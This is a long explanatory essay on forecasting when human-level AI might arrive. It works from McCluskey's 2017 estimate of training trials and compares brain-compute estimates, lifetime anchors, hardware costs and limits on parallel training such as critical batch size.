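# How many full training trials human-level AI would take, and how many years that implies

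## The question and McCluskey's 2017 estimate

Human-level artificial intelligence means a system with at least as much general intelligence as an average human adult. Some forecasters estimate how much computing a human brain does, then use the date when a developer could afford that much as a rough date for human-level AI. This leaves out the time needed to find a design that learns well enough to reach adult intelligence. If the first design fails, the developer must change it and train again, which takes more money and time. Human-level AI could therefore arrive months or decades after the hardware becomes affordable, depending on how many attempts are needed and how many can run at once.

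Peter McCluskey estimated the length of that gap in *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), on his blog Bayesian Investor. He guessed that developers would need tens to thousands of attempts, and that these would take 10 to 30 years.

### Basic terms

Developers train a modern AI system by having a computer repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model (its parameters) until the model performs well. The whole process, from start to finish, is called a training run. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as additions) and the speed of the machines in FLOP/s (operations per second).

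Human-equivalent compute is the number of FLOP/s thought to be enough to match what a human brain does in real time. The figure is very uncertain. Estimates collected by AI Impacts, a project that researches AI forecasting, range from 3×10¹³ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, with a median of 10¹⁸. The start date is the first year a developer could afford human-equivalent compute.

A human-equivalent year is the amount of computation that human-equivalent compute performs in one year, about 3×10²⁵ FLOP at the median estimate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its AI rules gives 10²³ FLOP, some 300 times less, as typical for training a model with one billion parameters. Because a human-equivalent year measures work rather than elapsed time, machines with ten times human-equivalent compute could finish one in about five weeks of wall-clock time (time on the calendar), if the work divided cleanly among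 them.

A trial is one complete attempt to train a system, from its starting state until a developer can judge whether it has adult-level generality. Later rounds of training on the same system belong to the same trial. The European Commission similarly counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the "large pre-training run" and includes the provider's later work on the model, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A full-scale run is a training run at the size of the intended final system. A small-scale experiment is a cheaper run that a developer uses to predict the results of a full-scale run.

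Capacity is the number of trials a developer can afford to run at the same time. Serial depth is the number of rounds of trials that must run one after another because each depends on the results of the last. A hundred trials that can all start on the same day have a serial depth of one. If each trial's design depends on the previous trial's results, the serial depth is a hundred, and extra money for parallel trials does not help.

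### Turing's child machine

The idea of raising a machine, judging the result and trying again goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought programming an adult mind by hand would be too slow. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, he estimated that it would take sixty workers fifty years, with nothing thrown away. He suggested programming a child's mind instead and then educating it, which he assumed would take about as much work as educating a human child. "We cannot expect to find a good child-machine at the first attempt," he wrote, so the experimenter must teach one machine, see how well it learns, then try another. He compared this to evolution but hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would improve it. He did not estimate how many attempts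 would be needed. He considered the problem mainly one of programming and thought the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough.

### Computing power as the main limit

McCluskey also assumed trial and error but took the opposite view of hardware. He was about 60% confident that available computing power would be the most important factor in the speed of an AI takeoff, the rise of AI to human ability and beyond.

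Part of his evidence came from software. In several fields, algorithms had improved about as fast as hardware, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued that better hardware was causing the improvement. McCluskey thought this plausible, since researchers with more computing power can test more ideas. He also suspected a selection effect, because people rarely study algorithmic progress in fields where it has slowed, such as sorting or file compression.

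McCluskey then considered four things that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had listed as holding such networks back. He counted slow computers as clear evidence that progress depends on hardware. He counted the wrong choice of non-linearity (the simple function that each artificial neuron applies to its input) as weak evidence for the same view, because theory had delayed the better choice and its success was hard to explain theoretically even afterwards. He took badly chosen starting values for the networks as mild evidence against his view, because an insight had solved that problem. He inferred little from the fourth item, a shortage of labelled data.

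His evolutionary evidence matters most for the later steps. Across species, scores on the best IQ-like tests rise with the logarithm of brain size, and large apes seem to have brains about as big as they can feed with a day's foraging. Following the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, McCluskey held that humans run the same general-purpose learning algorithms as other large primates and outdo them mainly by building on one another's knowledge. On this view, evolution had produced good general algorithms before humans appeared, and a shortage of processing power limited intelligence.

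Later work on language models also supports the link between hardware and algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual improvements from a small model, those they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total. Most of the gain they could reconstruct came from two changes whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. The first replaced the LSTM, an older network design, with the Transformer, which present language models use. The second was a better way to divide computing between the size of a model and the amount of its data. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding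 one.

McCluskey pictured researchers using more computers to test more ideas. Gundlach and colleagues instead found that a few ideas gave larger gains with more computing power. Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so their conclusions about large systems are extrapolations.

### The length of a machine childhood

McCluskey estimated that human-equivalent compute was becoming affordable around the time he wrote. He did not expect human-level AI to follow immediately, because training a system takes substantially more compute than running it, and he thought developers would have to do something like raising a child many times before they had a good enough starting point.

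To estimate how much computing one such childhood takes, McCluskey asked why large primates take years to learn to feed themselves. Natural selection should have favoured fast development of abilities that primates have long needed, so their slow development is moderate evidence that no much faster way of learning is available. He cautioned that young primates may be waiting for their bodies to grow, and that their minds could have been ready sooner.

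*Development of foraging skills in two orangutan populations* (Schuppli, Forss and colleagues, 2016) bears directly on the caveat. It compared 26 young wild orangutans in Borneo and Sumatra with their mothers. The young had nearly adult diets at around weaning, at six to nine years of age. They mastered the harder feeding techniques some years later, but before they first reproduced, at 13 to 16. Their bodies kept growing until then, and the researchers concluded that energy for growth, not skill, best explains the length of immaturity. The time to adulthood is therefore a poor measure of learning time. The time to feeding independence, which McCluskey asked about, is a better measure, because the Sumatran orangutans, which have the more complex diet, reached adult feeding rates two to three years later than the Bornean ones.

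He next asked what limits the speed of learning. Infants take a long time to learn about walking, throwing and the permanence of objects, even though they get plenty of data about them. McCluskey argued that neither play nor sleep is wasted time. Play probably supplies useful data. The brain uses as much energy asleep as awake, and he cited a well-known psychological paper on memory for the idea that the hardest parts of learning, such as generalising, happen mostly while the brain replays experiences off-line. Spencer and Riggins (2022), in *Contributions of memory and brain development to the bioregulation of naps*, likewise say that naps in early childhood help learning by consolidating memories.

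McCluskey concluded that young primate brains spend at least a few hours a night, and quite possibly more than 12 hours in every 24, building general models of the world. *Understanding the Complexity of Sleep Disturbances in ASD*, an article on sleep in autism, reports that young children sleep for nearly half of every 24 hours. If the higher figure is right, some of the model-building would have to happen while they are awake.

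From these hours, McCluskey estimated that a trial would take 1 to 3 years of human-equivalent computing for a system with most of the cognitive abilities of a five-year-old. He did not show the arithmetic, but spread over five years, one year of computing is 4.8 hours a day and three years is 14.4 hours a day.

The estimate assumes that a machine learns about as efficiently as a primate. *On AI and Compute*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions this by noting that a person would need about 300 years to play as many games of Go as the program AlphaGo Zero played before it beat its predecessor. If machines needed a similar amount of practice relative to people for other skills, 1 to 3 human-equivalent years would be far too few. But the 300 years do not convert directly into human-equivalent years, because they are based on games rather than computing and because AlphaGo Zero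 ended up well above human level.

### Why the test comes at age five

McCluskey's target is adult-level intelligence, but his trial stops at the equivalent of a five-year-old. He explained this only indirectly, by saying that developers are looking for a good enough starting point. The rest of his argument suggests why five might be late enough. If building general models is the most demanding part of learning, and adult humans surpass apes largely through knowledge they get from others, then a system that has the models could acquire the rest later. Testing early also saves money, because a developer can drop a poor design without paying to finish training it.

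Physiology gives a little support for choosing age five, though McCluskey did not use this evidence. *Using the Gibbs Function as a Measure of Human Brain Development Trends* reports that the brain's energy use peaks at around four to five years, when its growth is nearly complete. None of this shows that a developer could tell from a machine at the level of a five-year-old which design will make a capable adult. AI Impacts set its "human-childhood milestone" at eighteen years of brain-level computing, which is 6 to 18 times McCluskey's figure for a trial. If developers had to wait that long before judging a design, every trial would need correspondingly more computing.

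### From one childhood to a date

McCluskey had based his estimate on evidence, however indirect, up to this point, but he openly guessed the number of trials, at tens to thousands. He didn't go higher because he expected developers to do much of their work on systems that need at most months of near-human-equivalent hardware, and to need full-scale tests for only a modest number of features. He pictured those features as add-on modules, comparable to whatever allowed early humans to pass knowledge to one another. This reasoning explains why most experiments could be small, but it doesn't yield a number for the full-scale ones, and his range spans a factor of about a hundred.

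A commenter whom McCluskey addressed as Robin challenged the guess. The commenter argued that a system must start with a lot of the right specifics about how to learn if it is to learn well, and that searching for them could take many times longer than bringing one system to maturity. The search would take longer if the starting state needed more detail. McCluskey agreed that human-level AI will need many specifics, but expected systems with more computing and data to acquire a growing share of them without human work. His example was Google's neural translation system, which had replaced software that depended more on people telling it how language works. The disagreement affects the number of training trials needed because developers must find by trial whatever a system cannot learn for itself.

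In a footnote, McCluskey considered whether developers could save time or money by reusing parts they had already trained. He assumed that this would be possible, but it did not seem common in the research of the time, which he took as weak evidence that it saves little of either. He thought this was probably because the parts that cost most to train are also the hardest to integrate with the rest. When another reader asked about this, he replied that the difficulties would recur with each moderately new version, and called his intuitions "fairly vague".

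Later practice gives some reason to doubt the footnote. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says that OpenAI's GPT-5 was probably not based on a substantially better pretrained model, and takes this as a sign that the company expected more from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. If that is right, a leading developer improved its main product without first making a much better base model. This is an outsider's inference, and it does not establish that OpenAI reused an old base model.

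McCluskey expected developers to run few trials at once at first, because nobody would pay for many. If the search lasted more than a decade, he expected them to run more in parallel as costs fell and wealth grew. He estimated "something like 10-30 years" between the first use of human-equivalent computing and human-level AI, but didn't show a calculation. One commenter expected a much faster search, with investment and cheaper specialised chips allowing developers to test thousands of designs within one or two years of the first near-human system.

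A gap of 10 to 30 years from 2017 ends between 2027 and 2047. McCluskey thought the yearly probability of human-level AI arriving would peak in the mid to late 2030s, and said his approach would have been mistaken if it had not arrived by 2100. He also set a lower bound of about five years, because AI researchers would probably see human-level AI coming if it were closer than that, and they did not talk or act as if they saw it coming. He warned at the start of the post that its conclusions were "annoyingly uncertain", and admitted that he had not widened the range to allow for errors in the model.

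The number of years depends on five quantities: the cost of a trial, its wall-clock time, the number of trials, how many must run one after another, and the developer's capacity. McCluskey argued at length only about the first. He guessed the number of trials and wrote a few sentences about capacity. He did not say how far extra machines could shorten a single trial, or how many trials would have to wait for the results of earlier ones. A thousand trials could take anywhere from a few years to centuries, depending on those two answers and on capacity.

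## What one trial costs, and when a developer could first afford it

The computing needed for one trial is the FLOP/s that would match a human brain, times the length of the upbringing in seconds, times a factor for how inefficiently the machine learns. McCluskey did not mention such a factor, so in effect he used 1, which means that the machine needs exactly as much computing as the brain estimate implies. The brain estimate matters most, because published values differ by more than ten powers of ten, while most proposals for the upbringing fall between one year and about thirty.

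### How much computing a brain does

The researchers disagree partly because they had different goals in mind. A computer that performs the same tasks as a brain may need far less power than one that reproduces the brain's inner workings.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates the computing power needed to perform the tasks the brain performs. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to what he called the mechanistic method, which estimates the FLOP/s needed to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to perform those tasks. The main input is the number of signals passed between neurons each second. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which builds on Carlsmith's work, gives his figures as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between neurons), each passing on a signal about 0.1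 to 2 times a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 2×10¹⁵ signals a second. The range Carlsmith found plausible runs from 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is one operation per signal at the low end, to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is about fifty per signal at the high end.

Carlsmith used three other methods as checks. The first takes the computing power that existing programs need to roughly match one part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. This gave him weak evidence that his range was not much too low. The second uses the brain's energy budget and Landauer's principle, a physical limit on how little energy a computation can use, to set a ceiling on the computing power needed. The third works from the amount of information that brain cells send one another, but he did not vet its results. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software,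 and put the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. He called the numbers back-of-the-envelope calculations, and warned that it is easier to show that some amount is enough than to show that less would not be.

McCluskey used higher figures. He took the middle three of the estimates that AI Impacts had compiled, which run from 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOP/s. They appear to be the ones in Grace (2015), in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, which lists five:

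- 3×10¹³, converted from a figure by the roboticist Hans Moravec
- 10¹⁶, from the futurist Ray Kurzweil
- 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵, from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who estimated the cost of emulating a brain at three levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest figure is for simulating a network of neurons that exchange spikes, the next adds the neurons' electrical behaviour, and the highest adds their chemistry. McCluskey's midpoint of 10¹⁹ is halfway, in powers of ten, between 10¹⁶ and 10²². Two of his three values are estimates for emulating a brain, so the midpoint is probably too high for a machine that only has to think as well as a person.

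Other estimates in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* are also lower. Eric Drexler compared narrow AI programs with the parts of the brain that do similar work and concluded that the brain's basic capacity is below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. AI Impacts estimated how fast the brain passes messages around and assumed, without having checked, that its ratio of messages to arithmetic is similar to that of supercomputers. This gave about 10¹⁶ to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

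In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give a high-end estimate of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. They used this as a starting point for estimating what an artificial system would need, and thought it 80% likely that the true requirement is within a factor of 10,000 in either direction. An engineered system might need less because its designers face fewer constraints than evolution did, or more because early versions of any technology are crude and chips have their own limits. The low end of their range, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, is well inside Carlsmith's plausible range, so the two positions differ less than their central figures do.

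### From a brain to a trial

A year has about 3.2×10⁷ seconds, so at McCluskey's midpoint brain estimate of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, his 1 to 3 human-equivalent years come to between 3×10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. He gave the years and the brain estimates but did not multiply them. With his full range of brain estimates, a trial would take between 3×10²³ and 10³⁰ FLOP, and with Carlsmith's median it would take between 3×10²² and 10²³.

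In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, published by AI Impacts, Carey (2018) proposes a milestone equal to the computation a human brain performs over an eighteen-year childhood. This is about 6×10²⁶ FLOP at the median brain estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and about 2×10²² and 6×10³³ FLOP at the lowest and highest estimates. Carey says the milestone applies only if the machine has a learning algorithm about as efficient as a person's, similar built-in knowledge, and similar data. If it instead needs 300 years of experience, as AlphaGo Zero did, the median rises to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

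Cotra called her version the lifetime anchor. Her target was transformative AI, meaning AI that could speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold. She assumed that an intelligent person reaches peak productivity about a billion seconds, or 32 years, after birth. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that is 10²⁴ FLOP. She then multiplied by a central inefficiency factor of 1,000 to get 10²⁷ FLOP.

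Her result coincidentally equals the top of McCluskey's range. His estimate of the brain's computing power is 10,000 times hers, but she assumes an upbringing roughly ten times as long as his three years and multiplies by an efficiency factor of 1,000, which he doesn't include. Combining her brain estimate with his upbringing and efficiency assumptions gives a trial that needs 10,000 times less compute than either of theirs.

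### The dispute over the inefficiency factor

Cotra gave several reasons for a large factor:

- Existing systems already needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on text that would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, went through about 10,000 lifetimes of experience.
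- She expected an artificial system to need about ten times the brain's FLOP/s. A bigger model also needs more training data, so this penalty counts twice and comes to about a hundred.
- In a brief comparison of human technologies with natural counterparts, the human products cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture, but only 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run. Cotra thought that training a system resembles manufacturing it.
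- Babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects, which developers would have to supply by trial and error or by extra training.

She settled on 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily" and gave the factor a very wide distribution, with a long tail of higher values.

Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, replied that the factor should be well below 1. He assumed, without fully believing it, that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's neural networks, that people can understand this algorithm, and that researchers will eventually find it. On those assumptions, how much data current models need is irrelevant, because a machine with the brain's algorithm should need about as much data as a brain.

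Byrnes also argued that Cotra's comparison with manufactured goods counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already translated neurons and synapses into operations on a computer chip, and that translation includes the chip's disadvantage. Byrnes used electricity as an example. He roughly estimated that a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would draw about 200 kilowatts, compared with 20 watts for a brain, which already makes it 10,000 times less efficient. Nobody would then multiply by another thousand, to get 200 megawatts, just because human products are generally less efficient than natural ones.

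Byrnes explained why the factor might be below 1 by comparing two ways to multiply numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that does the multiplication, which takes far longer. Carlsmith's figure is closer to the computation needed to simulate the calculator. Byrnes also gave an example from the brain, a circuit of perhaps 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity round and round. A programmer who knows what the circuit does could replace it with one line of code for a sine wave. Byrnes expected the savings only after a few years of work on the new algorithm, and thought that a full training run could then plausibly cost less than $10 million.

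Byrnes is right about the manufactured goods, but his broader conclusion depends on someone discovering the algorithm. Cotra's evidence about data still applies to large neural networks, which leading developers train today, but it doesn't directly determine how much computing a trial needs. AlphaStar's 10,000 lifetimes of experience took about 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of Cotra's figure for a single human lifetime, because its network was far smaller than a brain. Extra experience multiplies the computing needed for a trial only if the model is also about as large as a brain.

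Cotra also doubted the lifetime anchor, because if it were correct, there was a good chance that a company could already have trained transformative AI for between $30 million and $1 billion, and rich companies had not done so. Byrnes answered that a company cannot use an algorithm that nobody has discovered. Cotra gave more weight to a calculation in which a trial requires much more computation. It assumes a model with about 3×10¹⁴ parameters, running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, whose need for data grows with its size as it does in present networks. The total computation then depends on how much experience the model must go through before it becomes clear whether a change to its parameters has helped. With the methods of 2020, her medians ranged from 10³¹ FLOP if seconds of experience are enough to 10³⁸ FLOP if the model needs years. Even the lowest of these is ten thousand times her central figure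 for the lifetime anchor.

### Comparison with real training runs

Industry analyses suggest that leading models have taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train since at least OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* puts current frontier models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus at around 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP.

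| Estimate | Brain (FLOP/s) | Upbringing | Inefficiency factor | One trial (FLOP) | Size relative to Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCluskey's upbringing, Carlsmith's brain | 10¹⁵ | 1 to 3 years | 1 | 3×10²² to 10²³ | 1/16,000 to 1/5,000 |
| Byrnes | 10¹⁵ | 30 years | below 1 | below 10²⁴ | below 1/500 |
| Carey | 10¹⁸ | 18 years | 1 | 6×10²⁶ | 1.2 |
| McCluskey's midpoint | 10¹⁹ | 1 to 3 years | 1 | 3×10²⁶ to 10²⁷ | 0.6 to 2 |
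| Cotra's lifetime anchor | 10¹⁵ | 32 years | 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 2 |
| McCluskey's upbringing, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' brain | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 1 to 3 years | 1 | 3×10²⁷ to 10²⁹ | 6 to 190 |

xAI has already done about as much computing in one run as McCluskey's midpoint estimate for a trial. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its forecasters whether anyone will reach 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027.

The figures for real runs are uncertain. Developers often keep them secret, and Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. Such an estimate is not independent evidence of how much ability a given amount of compute produces. Some developers may also have done larger runs without disclosing them.

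A training run can use as many FLOP as a human childhood without producing a child's abilities. By Carlsmith's median estimate, AlphaStar used as much computing in 2019 as a human brain does in three years, and it learned to play one video game. The computing has to run a design that learns the right things from the right experience, and McCluskey expected developers to search for such a design.

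Among language models, too, a larger run does not always give a better model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, though GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text. Epoch roughly estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer do the earlier stage with a tenth of the computing and lose no performance. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was among the largest models of its time, yet it did not clearly outperform its competitors' best models on standard tests.

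### When a developer could first afford it

The start date also depends on the price of computing in some known year, how fast that price falls, and how much a developer will pay. Grace put the price in 2015 at about 10⁻¹³ dollars for one FLOP/s running for an hour. At that price, human-equivalent compute of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have cost $1,000 an hour, and 10²² FLOP/s $1 billion an hour. McCluskey expected the price to fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years and thought the slower end more realistic.

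He considered developers who would pay between $100,000 and $1 million an hour, and used $500,000 with his midpoint of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. That much computing cost $1 million an hour at the 2015 price, so the price had to halve. This takes between one and four years at his rates, which gave him a date of "approximately now", meaning 2017. His latest date, 2063, combines the highest estimate, which cost $1 billion an hour, with a developer who would pay only $100,000 an hour and the slowest fall in price. The price then has to fall by a factor of 10,000, and each factor of ten takes 12 years.

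The same calculation works for the other brain estimates. Each date's distance from 2015 is the number of powers of ten between the 2015 price and $500,000 an hour, multiplied by the years each tenfold fall in price takes. For dates before 2015, the table uses four years per tenfold fall, roughly the pace that AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* gives for the preceding 25 years. For later dates, it uses McCluskey's 4 to 12 years. The last column adds his gap of 10 to 30 years.

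| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Who uses it | Price per hour in 2015 | Start date at $500,000 an hour | Human-level AI after a gap of 10 to 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's median | $100 | about 2000 | 2010 to 2030 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil; McCluskey's low figure | $1,000 | about 2004 | 2014 to 2034 |
| 10¹⁸ | Carey | $100,000 | about 2012 | 2022 to 2042 |
| 10¹⁹ | McCluskey's midpoint | $1 million | 2016 to 2019 | 2026 to 2049 |
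| 10²⁰ | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low | $10 million | 2020 to 2031 | 2030 to 2061 |
| 10²¹ | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high | $100 million | 2024 to 2043 | 2034 to 2073 |
| 10²² | McCluskey's high figure | $1 billion | 2028 to 2055 | 2038 to 2085 |

The start dates span more than fifty years, while McCluskey's estimate of the gap, 10 to 30 years, spans only twenty. In this model, uncertainty about the brain therefore makes the date of human-level AI more uncertain than uncertainty about the gap does.

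Later prices narrow the range somewhat. Epoch puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million, or a dollar per 10¹⁸ FLOP. At Grace's price, 10¹⁸ FLOP would have cost about $28 in 2015. That drop over ten years is equivalent to a tenfold fall about every seven years, near the middle of McCluskey's range. The comparison is rough, since Grace's price is based on the rated speed of cheap hardware and Epoch's figures on the work done in an actual run. If the pace is right and continues, the start dates for 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP/s become about 2024, 2031 and 2038.

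Developers have also become willing to pay more than McCluskey expected. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $5.7 million an hour, which is eleven times McCluskey's figure. At the price per FLOP of Grok 4's training, that would buy about 1.6×10²¹ FLOP/s. OpenAI could pay for even the higher of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' brain estimates in 2026, but only by using most of the computing it also needs for its customers and other research. It still could not afford the 10²² FLOP/s at the top of McCluskey's range.

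Carlsmith noted that besides doing enough arithmetic, a computer needs enough memory and must move information to the right place fast enough, or its processors will sit idle. AI Impacts estimated that hardware that matched the brain at moving information cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour in 2015. This was already below McCluskey's threshold, so on that estimate the need to move information would not push any start date past 2015.

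Some forecasters use a stricter test of what is affordable. Grace looked for the year in which human-equivalent compute would cost no more than a worker earning $100 an hour. Moravec's brain estimate passed that test in about 2009, and Kurzweil's would have passed it around 2019. Sandberg and Bostrom's three estimates would pass it in 2027, 2043 and 2055. AI Impacts found that, by its own brain estimate, the cheapest hardware in 2017 had just become competitive with such a worker. The test is a good guide to when companies might replace employees with machines, but it is less useful for dating the start of a search, because a developer may pay far more for a first system than the system could earn by the hour. Moving the threshold from $500,000 to $100 an hour delays the start by at least 15 years, as much as a brain estimate thousands of times higher would.

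McCluskey's own threshold of $500,000 an hour has the opposite fault. He admitted that this was more than any organisation seemed willing to pay in 2017. At that rate, one trial of 1 to 3 human-equivalent years would have cost between $4 billion and $13 billion. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero, the largest experiment of the time, had cost about $10 million, including preliminary runs. The early dates in the table are even less realistic, because nobody in 2000 was going to spend billions of dollars training a neural network. With Carlsmith's estimate, the shorter gaps in McCluskey's range have already passed, but no developer was running trials for many of those years.

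It may be more useful to count from the year when a developer first used a whole trial's worth of computing on one system. At McCluskey's midpoint, that was probably 2025, when Grok 4 reached about 1.6 human-equivalent years. A gap of 10 to 30 years would then end between 2035 and 2055 instead of between 2027 and 2047. At Carlsmith's median of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it had happened by 2017, when AlphaGo Zero used about 1.6×10²³ FLOP by Carey's figures, or five human-equivalent years, so the original window doesn't change. By Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' estimate, even Grok 4 used less than one trial's worth, between six days and two months of human-equivalent computing.

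Spending also affects how far an error in the brain estimate moves the forecast. If a developer's hourly budget stays fixed, a brain estimate ten times higher delays the forecast start by 4 to 12 years. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025. While growth continues at that rate, the delay is less than two years.

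## Whether more machines can shorten a single trial

A trial that gives a system 30 years of experience may take less than 30 years to run. A computer may run a brain-sized model faster than a brain, and many copies of the model might learn from different experiences at once. Forecasters call the length of the system's experience subjective time, to distinguish it from wall-clock time.

Byrnes used AlphaStar, whose training took 10²³ FLOP and 14 days, to estimate the wall-clock time of one trial. At Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing speed, an upbringing of 30 subjective years would take 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as much, so the same machines would need about 140 days. Each second of real time would cover about 80 seconds of subjective time. Developers now have far more computing power. A cluster that could do Grok 4's 5×10²⁶ FLOP in three months would do 10²⁴ FLOP in about four hours,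 if the work could be split across the whole cluster.

Byrnes warned that his calculation works only if a brain-like algorithm is at least as easy to divide among machines as AlphaStar's was.

### Updates and the critical batch size

During training, a computer takes a batch of examples, works out from each one how to change the model's parameters to reduce its errors, averages the results and updates the model. The simplest way to use more machines is to give each one a share of the batch. For language models, engineers usually measure the batch in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

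The updates have to happen in order, because each one starts from the parameters that the last one produced. A larger batch therefore saves time only if the model then needs fewer updates. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) explains why larger batches reduce the number of updates only up to a point. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters. Averaging over more examples removes noise, so each update can safely be larger. Once the estimate is nearly exact, doubling the batch doubles the computation per update but hardly improves the update.

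The critical batch size marks the change between the two situations. If S is the number of updates needed to reach a given level of performance, M is the smallest number that could ever be enough, B is the batch size and C is the critical batch size, their formula can be written as:

S = M × (1 + C/B)

A run of S updates at batch size B uses S × B data in total, which equals M × (B + C), where M is the minimum number of updates and C is the critical batch size. At the critical batch size, the run takes twice the minimum number of updates and uses twice the minimum amount of data.

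Suppose a language model needs at least a million updates and has a critical batch size of 10 million tokens. Suppose also that the developer adds machines in proportion to the batch size, so every update takes four seconds.

| Batch size (tokens) | Machines, relative to first row | Updates | Data (tokens) | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 11 million | 11 trillion | 509 days |
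| 10 million | 10 | 2 million | 20 trillion | 93 days |
| 100 million | 100 | 1.1 million | 110 trillion | 51 days |

The first tenfold increase in machines saves more than a year and less than doubles the computing. The second tenfold increase saves six weeks and multiplies the computing by five and a half. However many machines are used, the run takes at least 46 days, the time for a million updates.

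McCandlish and colleagues derived the formula from assumptions they called unfounded, but found that it matched experiments on eight tasks to within roughly a factor of ten. The largest useful batches ranged from tens of thousands of images in image recognition to millions of time steps in the video game Dota 2. They expected more complex tasks to have larger useful batches. If that holds for a system that has to learn nearly everything a person can, many machines could work on its training at once.

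The critical batch size also seems to grow with the amount of training data. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found this in experiments on language models, and found that model size made no difference. It quotes an earlier fit in which the useful batch grows with the data to the power of 0.47, so ten times as much data allows a batch about three times as large and takes about 3.4 times as many updates, instead of ten. For 10 trillion tokens, the fit gives a batch of about 30 million tokens and some 400,000 updates, if the developer accepts 20% more data than the minimum. But the fit comes from a model with 302 million parameters, far smaller than a leading one.

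Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size more directly. They took saved copies of two partly trained language models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at different batch sizes and looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably worsen the result. The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens, with a similar pattern in both models. They then trained the smaller model again, starting with a small batch and doubling it twice. This took 43% fewer updates than the original run and gave a slightly better model.

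If the critical batch size levels off, a run with ten times as much data will take ten times as many updates. Merrill and colleagues were unsure whether their measurements fit the steady growth that Bergsma and colleagues reported.

Smaller training runs still have room for larger batches. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) describes tests of a small language model trained on 10.4 billion tokens, with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The largest batch cut the number of updates from about 40,000 to 5,000, with almost no effect on the model's final error.

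### Delay between chips

Developers can also divide the work within an update. They can split each layer's calculations across chips, put different layers on different chips, or, in models where each token uses only some of the parameters, put different groups of parameters on different chips. All of these methods require the chips to exchange results.

In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a run these exchanges allow. If a developer splits only the batch, each chip must receive about two numbers for every parameter in the model at every update, however few examples it has processed. Adding chips gives each one less arithmetic to do but hardly reduces the data it receives, so eventually the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

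The layers of a network also have to run in order, because each uses the output of the one before. Even a very short message between chips takes some time to arrive, so an update through many layers has a minimum duration. Because updates must run one after another, this minimum limits how much training fits into a given period.

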